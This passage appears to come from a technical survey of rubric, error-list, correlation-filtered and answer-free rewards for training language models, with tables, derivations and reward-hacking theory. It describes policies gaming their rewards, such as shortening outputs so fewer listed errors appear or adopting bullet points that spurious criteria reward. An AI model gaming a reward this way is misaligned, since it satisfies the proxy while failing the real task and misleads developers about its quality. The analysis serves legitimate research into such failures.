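- **Verification details:** one or more explanations of how to recognize the error in a new trace.

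For example, an entry under the keyword "integration" might describe forgetting to change the limits of an integral after a substitution. The lists contained between 234 and 296 entries, too many to compare carefully with every trace. The judge therefore first selects the keywords that fit the trace, then reads only the entries with those keywords. If any entry applies, the judge labels the whole trace wrong.

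Before training, the researchers tested whether the lists helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify traces. A model first condensed each trace to the steps that influenced its final answer, so that the judge would not penalize abandoned ideas. The table shows the percentage of wrong traces that the judge caught and the percentage of correct ones that it accepted. The acceptance rates are calculated from the reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two percentages.

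| Subject | Wrong traces caught, no list | Wrong traces caught, with list | Correct traces accepted, no list | Correct traces accepted, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 63 | 100 | 72 |
| Maths | 16 | 61 | 92 | 56 |
| Chemical engineering | 78 | 83 | 58 | 60 |

The judge approved nearly every trace in software and maths when it had no list, but rejected many more with one, including correct traces as well as wrong ones. In maths, balanced accuracy rose only from 54% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The benefit also depended on the model. When Qwen3-235B wrote the lists and judged the traces, balanced accuracy rose in maths and chemical engineering but fell from 63% to 54% in software. On philosophy and psychology questions, Claude's balanced accuracy was 57% with or without a list.

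Matching entries to traces seems to be the weak point. The researchers ran Claude on the training traces, including all the wrong ones the errors came from. Even with the list, it caught only 44% of the wrong software traces and 43% of the wrong maths traces. Claude had been able to describe these errors when it could see the correct solution, but it often failed to recognize them without the solution.

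The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,600 problems with worked solutions. They then collected 200 wrong traces from this model, and Claude turned them into a list of errors. The model trained on 1,400 further maths problems, with Nova Lite, a small Amazon model, as the judge. A trace earned a reward of 1 if the judge found none of the listed errors in it, and 0 otherwise.

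Maths accuracy was 5.5% before reinforcement learning. It reached 10.5% with Nova Lite judging without a list, 15.2% with the list, and 16.1% with an outcome reward based on verified answers. The list therefore recovered most of the benefit of verified answers with about a seventh as many labelled problems. In software, the model produced a patch that ran without an error on 2.5% of tasks with the plain judge and 20% with the list. But it solved only two of the 80 tasks (2.5%).

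These are the highest scores each run reached when the researchers tested the policy on the same 340 maths problems every ten updates. Choosing the highest score takes advantage of lucky fluctuations and hides any later decline. It also requires correct answers to the 340 test problems, which a developer would have to obtain in addition to the error list. The difference in score between using the error list and using verified answers is about three of the 340 problems.

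The policy also found an undesirable way to earn the reward. Its outputs became much shorter at around the point where its training reward peaked. A trace with few steps offers few places for a listed error to appear, so an error list can reward a policy for showing less of its work. Weir and colleagues responded with a penalty for short outputs:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{200-\ell}{200}\right)$$

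Here, ℓ is the length of the output, so the penalty disappears at a length of 200. With the penalty, the best accuracy rose by 4.7 points to 19.9%, higher than the 16.1% from verified answers. The comparison is not fair, because the verified run had no length penalty. However, the researchers had chosen the training settings to suit the verified reward. The experiment shows that an error list can replace many correct answers, but it needs a second rule to stop the policy from avoiding errors by writing less.

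### Criteria that track correct answers

AutoRubric and the error lists select traces by their answers and then rely on a model to find the important features. RLCER, a method from Sheng and colleagues at ByteDance and two universities, instead uses the answers to test each criterion separately. One model acts as both reasoner and proposer, with a different prompt for each role. The reasoner produces eight traces for a problem. The proposer reads the problem and one of those traces, then writes 5 to 15 criteria, each worth between −5 and 5 points. A separate judge, which does not change during training, decides which traces meet which criteria.

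A criterion counts as valid only if it satisfies two conditions:

$$\mathrm{corr}(v_k, z) > 0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{std}(v_k) > 0$$

The list v records whether each of the eight traces meets criterion k, and z records whether each answer is correct. The correlation between v and z is 1 if exactly the correct traces meet the criterion, and 0 if correct and wrong traces meet it at the same rate. The standard deviation of v is zero if all the traces meet the criterion or none do, so the second condition removes these saturated criteria.

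Suppose four of the eight traces are correct. If three correct traces and one wrong trace check the answer by substitution, that criterion has a correlation of 0.5 and qualifies. If a second wrong trace also checks its answer, the correlation falls to 0.26, and the criterion still qualifies. With so few traces, an irrelevant criterion can also qualify by chance. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, no criterion can qualify because the correlation is undefined. RLCER therefore adds nothing on problems that the policy always or never solves, whereas AutoRubric's stored checkpoints can still distinguish between traces on a problem that has become easy.

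The reasoner's reward is the sum of two parts. The outcome part is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The criteria part is the total points for the valid criteria that the trace meets, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A correct trace therefore gets between 1 and 2, and a wrong trace between −1 and 0. The criteria can change how correct traces rank against each other, but a wrong trace always scores below a correct one.

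The proposer's reward is the share of its criteria that are valid, plus a point for correct formatting, which encourages it to replace saturated criteria. When the researchers removed the reward for validity, the average correlation between criteria and correct answers stayed flat, and the criteria became steadily easier for the policy to meet. With the reward, the correlation rose during training, the criteria became harder to meet, and the policy eventually solved more maths problems.

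The method requires no human-written criteria, but it depends on a stronger model. Sheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on 40,000 examples from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, half showing how to solve problems and half showing how to propose criteria. Initially, Doubao proposed only criteria that the trace it was given already met. They corrected this by requiring the trace to score below the midpoint of its own rubric, which forced the model to identify possible improvements.

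### Results with and without the outcome reward

To test whether the criteria carried useful information, the researchers removed the outcome part of the reward and trained the reasoner on the criteria score alone. Accuracy on two maths competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, still improved steadily. When they replaced the criteria score with a random number between 0 and 1 as a control, accuracy did not improve, and it dropped suddenly after about 200 updates. The control rules out the possibility that any varying reward would have produced the gain.

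The run without an outcome reward still depended on correct answers, because they determined which criteria were valid. It shows that information about correctness can reach the policy through written criteria, but not that the model could judge its reasoning without an answer key. A control run with rewards based on criteria that failed the validity rule would show how much the rule contributes.

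The main experiment compares the full method with training on an outcome reward alone. Both start from the same fine-tuned models and train only on maths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test set | 4B, outcome only | 4B, RLCER | 8B, outcome only | 8B, RLCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
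| GPQA-Diamond | 44.2 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 39.8 | 40.2 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| SuperGPQA, medicine | 28.5 | 31.6 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| SuperGPQA, science | 42.9 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 50.3 |

Across the seven tests, the 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 0.9 points and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.3. The smaller model did worse on science and the larger one did worse on medicine, while the smaller model's AIME 2024 score did not change. Each SuperGPQA subset has only 100 questions, and the larger model's 2.7-point gain on AIME 2024 corresponds to less than one extra problem out of 30. The average gains are encouraging, particularly because the improvement extends beyond maths, but the individual differences are too small to support firm conclusions about any one subject.

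A published example shows how a doubtful criterion could enter the reward. The problem is to count the years after 2013 and before 10000 that consist of four consecutive digits in any order. The correct answer is 149, but the trace given to the proposer ended with 131. Sheng and colleagues highlight a sensible criterion that subtracts points for listing cases by hand instead of using a formula. The same rubric also awards 3 points for "hierarchical structuring (e.g., bullet points)". If the correct traces in a group happened to contain more bullet points, this criterion would count as valid, much like the numbered-list criterion in the burn example.

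The published rule also mishandles criteria that subtract points. For these, the judge records a 1 when the flaw is present. A genuine flaw should appear mostly in wrong traces and so correlate negatively with correctness. The rule as written would therefore reject it, and would accept only a "flaw" that accompanies correct answers. The formula needs a reversed sign for penalties.

### What correct answers add

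Checkable tasks suit this kind of training because a correct answer gives researchers evidence that does not come from the model writing the criteria. If the proposer in RLCER writes a plausible criterion that wrong traces meet as often as correct ones, researchers can see this by checking the answers, and the criterion gets no reward. They can run the same kind of test after training. Xie and colleagues found that traces with correct answers met 74.2% of the required steps and contained 2.5% of the listed mistakes, while traces with wrong answers met 24.7% of the steps and contained 24.2% of the mistakes.

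The method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* also uses one model to solve problems and write rubrics, but it doesn't use correct answers to train either role. When an old rubric stops separating the outputs, the method takes the outputs that scored highest and lowest under it and rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between them in the same direction. If the old rubric ranked a worse output above a better one, the method therefore rewards the new rubric for preserving a mistake that could have been corrected by checking the outputs against a correct answer.

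Even so, checking the final answer doesn't check the reasoning that led to it. Mang and colleagues made their model answer competition problems without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33–73% of the problems, depending on the test set, and for 83% of the problems on which the model had previously used a miracle step. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized many of these answers before training. A trace that jumps to a memorized answer still counts as correct, so a criterion that describes such traces can pass a correlation test as easily as one that describes sound reasoning.

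## Formal analysis of choosing criteria by correlation with correct answers

Sheng and colleagues keep a criterion if its correlation with correct answers exceeds 0.2 across eight rollouts. This rule can accept bad criteria even with a perfect judge and a reliable answer key. An irrelevant criterion can pass by chance, though this becomes rare in large samples. Meeting a criterion can also correlate with correct answers without causing them, and a larger sample of the same kind doesn't reveal this.

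### Passing by chance

Suppose four of the eight rollouts are correct, and four meet a criterion that has nothing to do with correctness, such as "uses bullet points". There are 70 equally likely ways to choose which four rollouts use bullet points. If k of those four are correct, the correlation is (2k − 4)/4.

| Correct rollouts among the four that meet the criterion | Correlation | Ways it can happen |
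|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 16 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1 |

The criterion passes when k is 3 or 4, so the probability is (16 + 1)/70, or about 24%.

A moderately larger sample makes this worse. If eight of 16 rollouts are correct and eight meet the criterion, the correlation is at least 0.25 when five or more of those that meet the criterion are correct. There are C(8, k)² ways for exactly k of them to be correct, so the probability of getting five or more by chance is (56² + 28² + 8² + 1²)/12,870, or about 31%. The next table repeats the calculation for larger samples, again split evenly.

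| Rollouts | Smallest result that passes | Correlation | Chance that an irrelevant criterion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 of 4 correct | 0.50 | 24% |
| 16 | 5 of 8 correct | 0.25 | 31% |
| 32 | 10 of 16 correct | 0.25 | 14% |
| 64 | 20 of 32 correct | 0.25 | 4% |

The 24% for eight rollouts is also optimistic, because it assumes that exactly four meet the criterion. If five do, they can't be split evenly between correct and wrong, and the criterion passes half the time. If each rollout has a 50% chance of using bullet points, the criterion passes 93 times in 256, or about 36% of the time. A rubric of ten such criteria would contribute three or four to the reward on average. With four correct and four wrong rollouts, every positive correlation is above 0.25, so a threshold of 0.2 passes the same criteria as a threshold of zero.

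### What averaging corrects

Luck should average out over the thousands of questions used in training. If 75% of correct rollouts and only 25% of wrong ones meet a relevant criterion, it passes about 89% of the time with four correct and four wrong rollouts, compared with 36% for the bullet-point criterion. A proposer rewarded for its share of valid criteria therefore gets much more reward, on average, by writing relevant ones. This fits the results in RLCER, where the average correlation rose during training only when the proposer received that reward.

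The reply works less well for the policy, the model that solves the problems. When bullet points are, by chance, more common in correct rollouts, the rule rewards them. When they are more common in wrong rollouts, the rule drops the criterion but doesn't penalize bullet points. If the proposer wrote this criterion for 1,000 such questions, the policy would be rewarded for bullet points on about 360 and punished for them on none, so the chance effects don't cancel out. The random-number control that Sheng and colleagues ran doesn't test for this, because random rewards favor no particular feature.

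The damage is limited because the outcome reward in RLCER keeps every correct rollout above every wrong one, and because the proposer should write fewer irrelevant criteria as it learns. Developers could also test a criterion on many questions at once, as Findeis and colleagues did with their principles, but this only works for criteria general enough to apply to more than one question.

### Accompanying correct answers without producing them

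Now suppose the correlation is real, and three of every four of the current policy's rollouts that meet a criterion are correct, compared with one of every four that don't meet it.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the criterion | 3 | 1 |
| Does not meet it | 1 | 3 |

The correlation is 0.5 and accuracy is 50%. The developer then trains the policy until every rollout meets the criterion.

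If the criterion is "checks the answer by substitution", meeting it may produce correct answers, because the check catches mistakes. The rollouts that used to skip the check now succeed 75% of the time like the others, so accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. But if the policy tends to use bullet points when it has already found a good approach, adding them to its other attempts leaves accuracy at 50%. In both cases, the share of rollouts that meet the criterion rises from half to all, so the criterion reward doubles, and a developer who watched only that reward couldn't tell whether accuracy had improved.

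Measuring the correlation again during training, as RLCER does, reveals a spurious criterion only late. The correlation for bullet points falls as wrong rollouts acquire them. If correct and wrong rollouts acquire them at the same rate, the correlation is still 0.29 when three-quarters of all rollouts have bullet points. It drops below 0.2 only at about 86%, when about four in five wrong rollouts have them. The correlation for the useful check also falls, to 0.45 and then 0.37 at the same two points, so a falling correlation does not prove that a criterion is spurious.

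The result also depends on how training changes the policy. Three-quarters of the existing outputs with bullet points are correct, so if training only made those outputs more frequent, accuracy would rise to 75% even though the bullet points had no effect. The gain disappears if the policy learns to add bullet points to outputs that would be wrong with or without them. A correlation doesn't show which case applies. Editing traces, as Feng and colleagues did, tests a feature's effect more directly.

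### What a correlation can guarantee

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy. They say reward hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. By this definition, the bullet-point policy whose accuracy stays at 50% is not hacking its reward. It would be if the formatting displaced useful reasoning and accuracy fell to 45%.

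Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a related bound:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

The gain is in standard deviations of the true reward, and r is the correlation under the base policy. The proxy is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and m is its mean after training. The χ² term measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved.

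In the example, r is 0.5. A rollout scores +1 if it meets the criterion and −1 if it doesn't, so m is 1 after training. If training only increases the frequency of old outputs that met the criterion, χ² is also 1 and the second term vanishes. The guaranteed gain is half a standard deviation, or 25 percentage points, which gives the 75% accuracy found above. If training instead makes wrong answers meet the criterion and accuracy stays at 50%, χ² is 5/3. The bound guarantees only about 40% accuracy in that case, so it no longer rules out a drop in accuracy. It doesn't apply if the trained policy writes outputs that the base policy never would.

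The correlation therefore guarantees an improvement only while the policy stays close to the one for which the correlation was measured. GRPO's penalty for drifting helps keep it close, but Sheng and colleagues trained without that penalty and relied on a new measurement of the correlation for each question.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

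- **Regressional:** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for noise. A criterion that passes by chance is an example.
- **Extremal:** Optimization pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. One check per trace may help, for instance, while 25 may not.
- **Causal:** Someone changes the proxy without changing the goal. A teacher who raises a student's grades doesn't increase what the student has learned, and bullet points added to a wrong solution don't correct it.
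- **Adversarial:** Another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

These failures can occur together. A policy that adds bullet points because they earn a reward resembles both the teacher and the cobra breeders. Distinguishing the failures is still useful because they need different remedies. More rollouts reduce the noise in the measured correlations, but they don't show what will happen outside the range the developer sampled. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional failure with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The team can anticipate this by expecting its tallest players to be less exceptional at basketball than their height suggests. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little warning.

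Over-optimizing a proxy can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that which occurs depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are common enough, strong optimization selects for them and makes results on the true goal worse. A correlation calculated from eight ordinary rollouts provides almost no information about errors this rare.

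### When a reward cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) examines when a proxy is completely safe to optimize. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policies are deterministic, meaning that each one always cleans the same rooms. Leaving out the kitchen is safe here because it is worth no more than the attic or the bedroom.

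This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy scores the first robot higher, by 1 to 0.9, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that once all random policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Considering only policies that already score highly doesn't avoid the problem.

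Language models choose their words partly at random, so a rubric that omits anything of value is hackable in this sense. But the definition is very strict. A proxy can count as hackable because of a policy that produces excellent results but scores badly on the proxy, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. Their theorem rules out a general proof that an incomplete rubric is safe, but it doesn't show how much harm a particular rubric will do. They conclude that developers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimization.

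### Why behavior does not reveal a goal

When there is no answer key, developers often derive criteria from human choices. This requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) model a person as a goal and a planner that turns the goal into behavior, which is all an observer sees.

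Suppose a person always picks the answer with a numbered list. They may like numbered lists and choose well, dislike them and always choose badly, or have no preference and pick them out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so observing more of those choices can't show which is right. Any goal fits any behavior if the observer can freely choose the planner, the rule that turns goals into choices.

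Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't infer someone's goals from their behavior by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, and the explanations people find reasonable tend to be more complex than absurd ones. The observer has to add an assumption that can't be derived from the behavior, such as that people usually choose what they prefer.

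Preference data can still be useful despite the theorem, because in practice people share many such assumptions. But the theorem means that a criterion can predict every choice in a dataset without describing what the people wanted. An answer key avoids part of this problem because the developer has already decided that correct answers are good, but it doesn't show which features of the reasoning are good in themselves.

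### Errors among the best outputs

A correlation gives equal weight to every output. But *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring errors among the best outputs do far more harm than those among the worst, because training makes the outputs with the highest rewards much more common.

In their analysis, each output has a true rank between 0 and 1 among the original policy's outputs. The proxy may put the outputs in a different order. Let t(u) be the true rank of the output that the proxy places at rank u. The trained policy's win rate against the original policy is then a weighted average of the true ranks:

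$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 w(u)\,t(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy. A smaller β means stronger optimization, which puts nearly all the weight w(u) on the outputs the proxy ranks highest. The table shows the win rates, in percent, that the formula gives for three proxies.

| Optimization | Correct ranking | Worst fifth in reverse order | Best fifth in reverse order |
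|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (β = 1) | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| Moderate (β = 0.1) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| Strong (β = 0.02) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 82.0 |

The three proxies look equally good under weak optimization. As optimization gets stronger, errors among the worst outputs stop mattering, and errors among the best outputs eventually make further training harmful.

RLCER's filter tests whether a criterion separates correct rollouts from wrong ones, which the outcome reward already does. At the top of the ranking, the criteria add an order among the correct rollouts, but the filter provides no evidence about which of those are better.

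However, the analysis assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so two equally good outputs always receive the same score. A spurious criterion breaks this assumption because it raises the score of a poor output that has the right formatting. The formula therefore applies to rewards that measure quality inaccurately, but not to rewards that also depend on other features of the output.

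Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-4.1 write rubrics and refine them by comparing pairs of answers. Some pairs came from a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences between two good answers and between two weaker ones, counting ties as errors. They also used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's medical answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the base model. All figures are percentages.

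| Rubric | Agreement on good answers | Agreement on weaker answers | Medical win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt | 40.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 |
| Refined with one weaker pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 22.4 |
| Refined with one strong pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 26.5 |
| Refined with four strong pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 31.4 |
| Refined with four strong pairs from varied models | 47.9 | 69.8 | 34.4 |

The comparison between one weaker pair and one strong pair is the cleanest, since both rubrics had one round of refinement. The strong pair improved agreement on good answers and raised the win rate by 4.1 points despite lower agreement on weaker answers, which supports the theory. But adding variety raised the win rate again while agreement on good answers fell slightly, so accuracy on good answers can't fully explain the higher win rates.

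The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results so that a mismatch between two judges would not affect the comparison. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench provide a more independent test, on which the score rose from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the varied strong pairs.

### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

A developer can also give some criteria more weight than others, rather than only keeping or discarding each one. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) propose a method called Rubric Response Theory. It borrows from educational testing, where a question that every student answers correctly does little to help identify the best student.

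The method assumes that each rollout has a single underlying quality, z. The probability that it meets criterion j is

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which a rollout has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a, which is always positive, controls how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it continues to train on the judge's decisions on new rollouts as the policy changes. The reward is the quality z that best explains which criteria the rollout met, given that extreme qualities are rare.

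Two rollouts with the same number of points can therefore receive different rewards. If rollouts of a given quality meet a criterion only 10% of the time, meeting it shifts the estimate of quality nine times as much as failing it, whereas if they meet it 90% of the time, failing it has the larger effect. The researchers prove that if the model is right and the criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights can make the best use of the judge's decisions at every level of quality.

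The proof depends on all the criteria measuring the same quality, but the method doesn't use correct answers to check this. If most of a rubric's criteria reward polished formatting, the estimated quality will largely measure polish, and a criterion that closely tracks polish will receive a high weight. The model also assumes that better rollouts are more likely to meet every criterion, so it can't represent a conflict between criteria, such as thoroughness and brevity.

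It also assumes that, among answers of equal quality, meeting one criterion doesn't change the probability of meeting another. Yazdani and colleagues found that estimated quality accounted for 73–85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the remaining dependence was between similarly worded criteria, so near-duplicates can still count twice.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts. The policy met an average of 73.4% of the criteria with ordinary weighted rubrics and 75.1% with the new method. The new method made little difference on two other models, lowering the score by 0.2 points on Qwen3.5-2B and raising it by 0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from one training run. The score is the share of criteria met according to a model judge, so a spurious criterion would go undetected.

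A further test suggests that knowing which criteria are hard contributes more to the benefit than knowing which ones separate rollouts most sharply. The researchers hid one of the judge's decisions and predicted it from the others. For a given criterion, the full method was no better at telling which rollouts met it than a simple count of the other criteria they met. The full method did better only when the test also required comparing different criteria, and it kept almost all of that advantage when every criterion had the same discrimination (how sharply it separates rollouts).

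The clearest practical gain is that training needs less judging. In 52–80% of cases, all the rollouts in a group received the same decision on a criterion, so the criterion did not distinguish between them. The method can judge only the criteria likely to be most informative. With half of the criteria judged, the policy scored within 0.1 points of ordinary training with all of them, and each training step on the medical and science prompts took about a quarter less time than with full judging.

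## Experiments that compute rewards from repeated samples without written criteria

Developers can also compute a reward directly from a model's outputs, without a judge or written criteria. They can count how often a partial solution leads to the right answer or how often an answer recurs across samples, or measure how confident the model is in the text it generates. GRPO can use the result in the same way as a rubric score.

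### Scoring a step by its continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used way to score individual reasoning steps. They cut a solution off after a step, had a model finish it several times, and compared the final answers with the known correct answer. The step's soft score is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard score is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

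For example, a problem asks for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and one side of 6. The other side is 4, so the answer is 24. A model writes three steps, and another model continues from each step eight times.

| Step | Continuations that reach 24 | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two adjacent sides add up to 10." | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| "The other side is 10 − 6 = 5." | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
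| "The area is 6 × 5 = 30." | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The second step contains the mistake, but its hard score is 1 because two continuations correct it. The hard scores therefore place the error one step too late.

Wang and colleagues scored the steps of about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight continuations per step. They trained a reward model on the hard scores so that it could rate new steps without further sampling, then used it to reward Mistral-7B after every step during training. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH. Training with a reward model that rated only whole solutions reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step scores added about two points on each test.

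The researchers also labelled 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard scores matched these labels 86% of the time, but more continuations made the match worse. If a model has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one continuation succeeds 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. The soft score doesn't have this problem, and it moved closer to the human labels with more continuations.

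### Recovery from wrong steps

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much these errors matter. The researchers, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, trained reward models on step labels from three sources and tested each model in two ways. One test was to find the first error in a solution, scored by F1, which combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. The other was to pick the best of eight solutions, scored by whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct.

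| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking the best of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues explain that continuations estimate the chance of eventual success, not whether the current step is correct. That estimate helps predict final answers, the only thing the second test checks. Even on that test, taking the most common of the eight answers did better, at 66.2%.

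Requiring at least three successes out of eight would mark the faulty step in the rectangle example as wrong. But every increase in the threshold made the reward models worse, perhaps because correct steps in hard problems also have few successful continuations. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies problems with images, reports that steps with only a few successful continuations behave like wrong steps mislabelled as correct and harm training. Both results could hold if it is best to leave such steps out of the training data instead of labelling them wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) counts a continuation as a failure if it corrects the step, which would lower the score of the faulty step in the rectangle example from 0.25 to 0.

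To address this, Zhang and colleagues reintroduced a judge and kept only the solutions in which the judge and the continuations located the first error in the same place. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Step scores still need an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains the policy on the test problems themselves, without their answers. The policy attempts each problem 64 times, and its most common final answer becomes the label. Rollouts that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

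Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond. On MATH-500, training with the vote worked nearly as well as training on the same problems with their correct answers.

The vote can also reward a mistake. Suppose the policy attempts the rectangle problem eight times. Five rollouts answer 30, two give the correct 24, and one answers 60.

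| Answer | Rollouts | Reward by vote | Advantage by vote | Advantage with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 24 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

GRPO makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely, so 30 should win the next vote by more. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for this growth. If a share p of rollouts gives the majority answer, the best policy for that reward raises the share to

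$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, the share answering 30 would grow from 62.5% to 82%, 92% and 97% over three rounds, while the share answering 24 would shrink from 25% to 2%. Real updates make only part of this change each round, but He and colleagues prove that the policy converges on the initial majority answer as long as that answer keeps winning the vote and each update increases its share.

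Zuo and colleagues offer a reason why wrong votes may do limited damage. At the start of training on the AIME, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The policy's wrong answers varied so much that, even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0.

Training can still encourage wrong answers when 92% of rewards are correct. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong: two answer 30, and the other six each give a different answer. Six of the eight rewards are correct, but the two rollouts answering 30 get an advantage of +1.73. An answer key would give all eight a reward of 0 and leave the policy unchanged. The share of correct labels is therefore a better indicator of which answers the training encourages.

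### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, don't compare answers at all. Their method, Intuitor, rewards the policy for being confident about each word it writes. At every position, the policy assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary. The reward, which they call self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

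$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{n\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big)$$

Here n is the number of words in the output, |V| is the vocabulary size, and p is the probability of word j at position i. With a vocabulary of four words, the value at one position is 0 if each word has a probability of 25%. It is 0.43 if one word has 70% and the others 10% each, and 2.08 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. The value doesn't depend on whether the most probable word is correct.

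The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and tested it on maths and programming. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | CRUXEval-O (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
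| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

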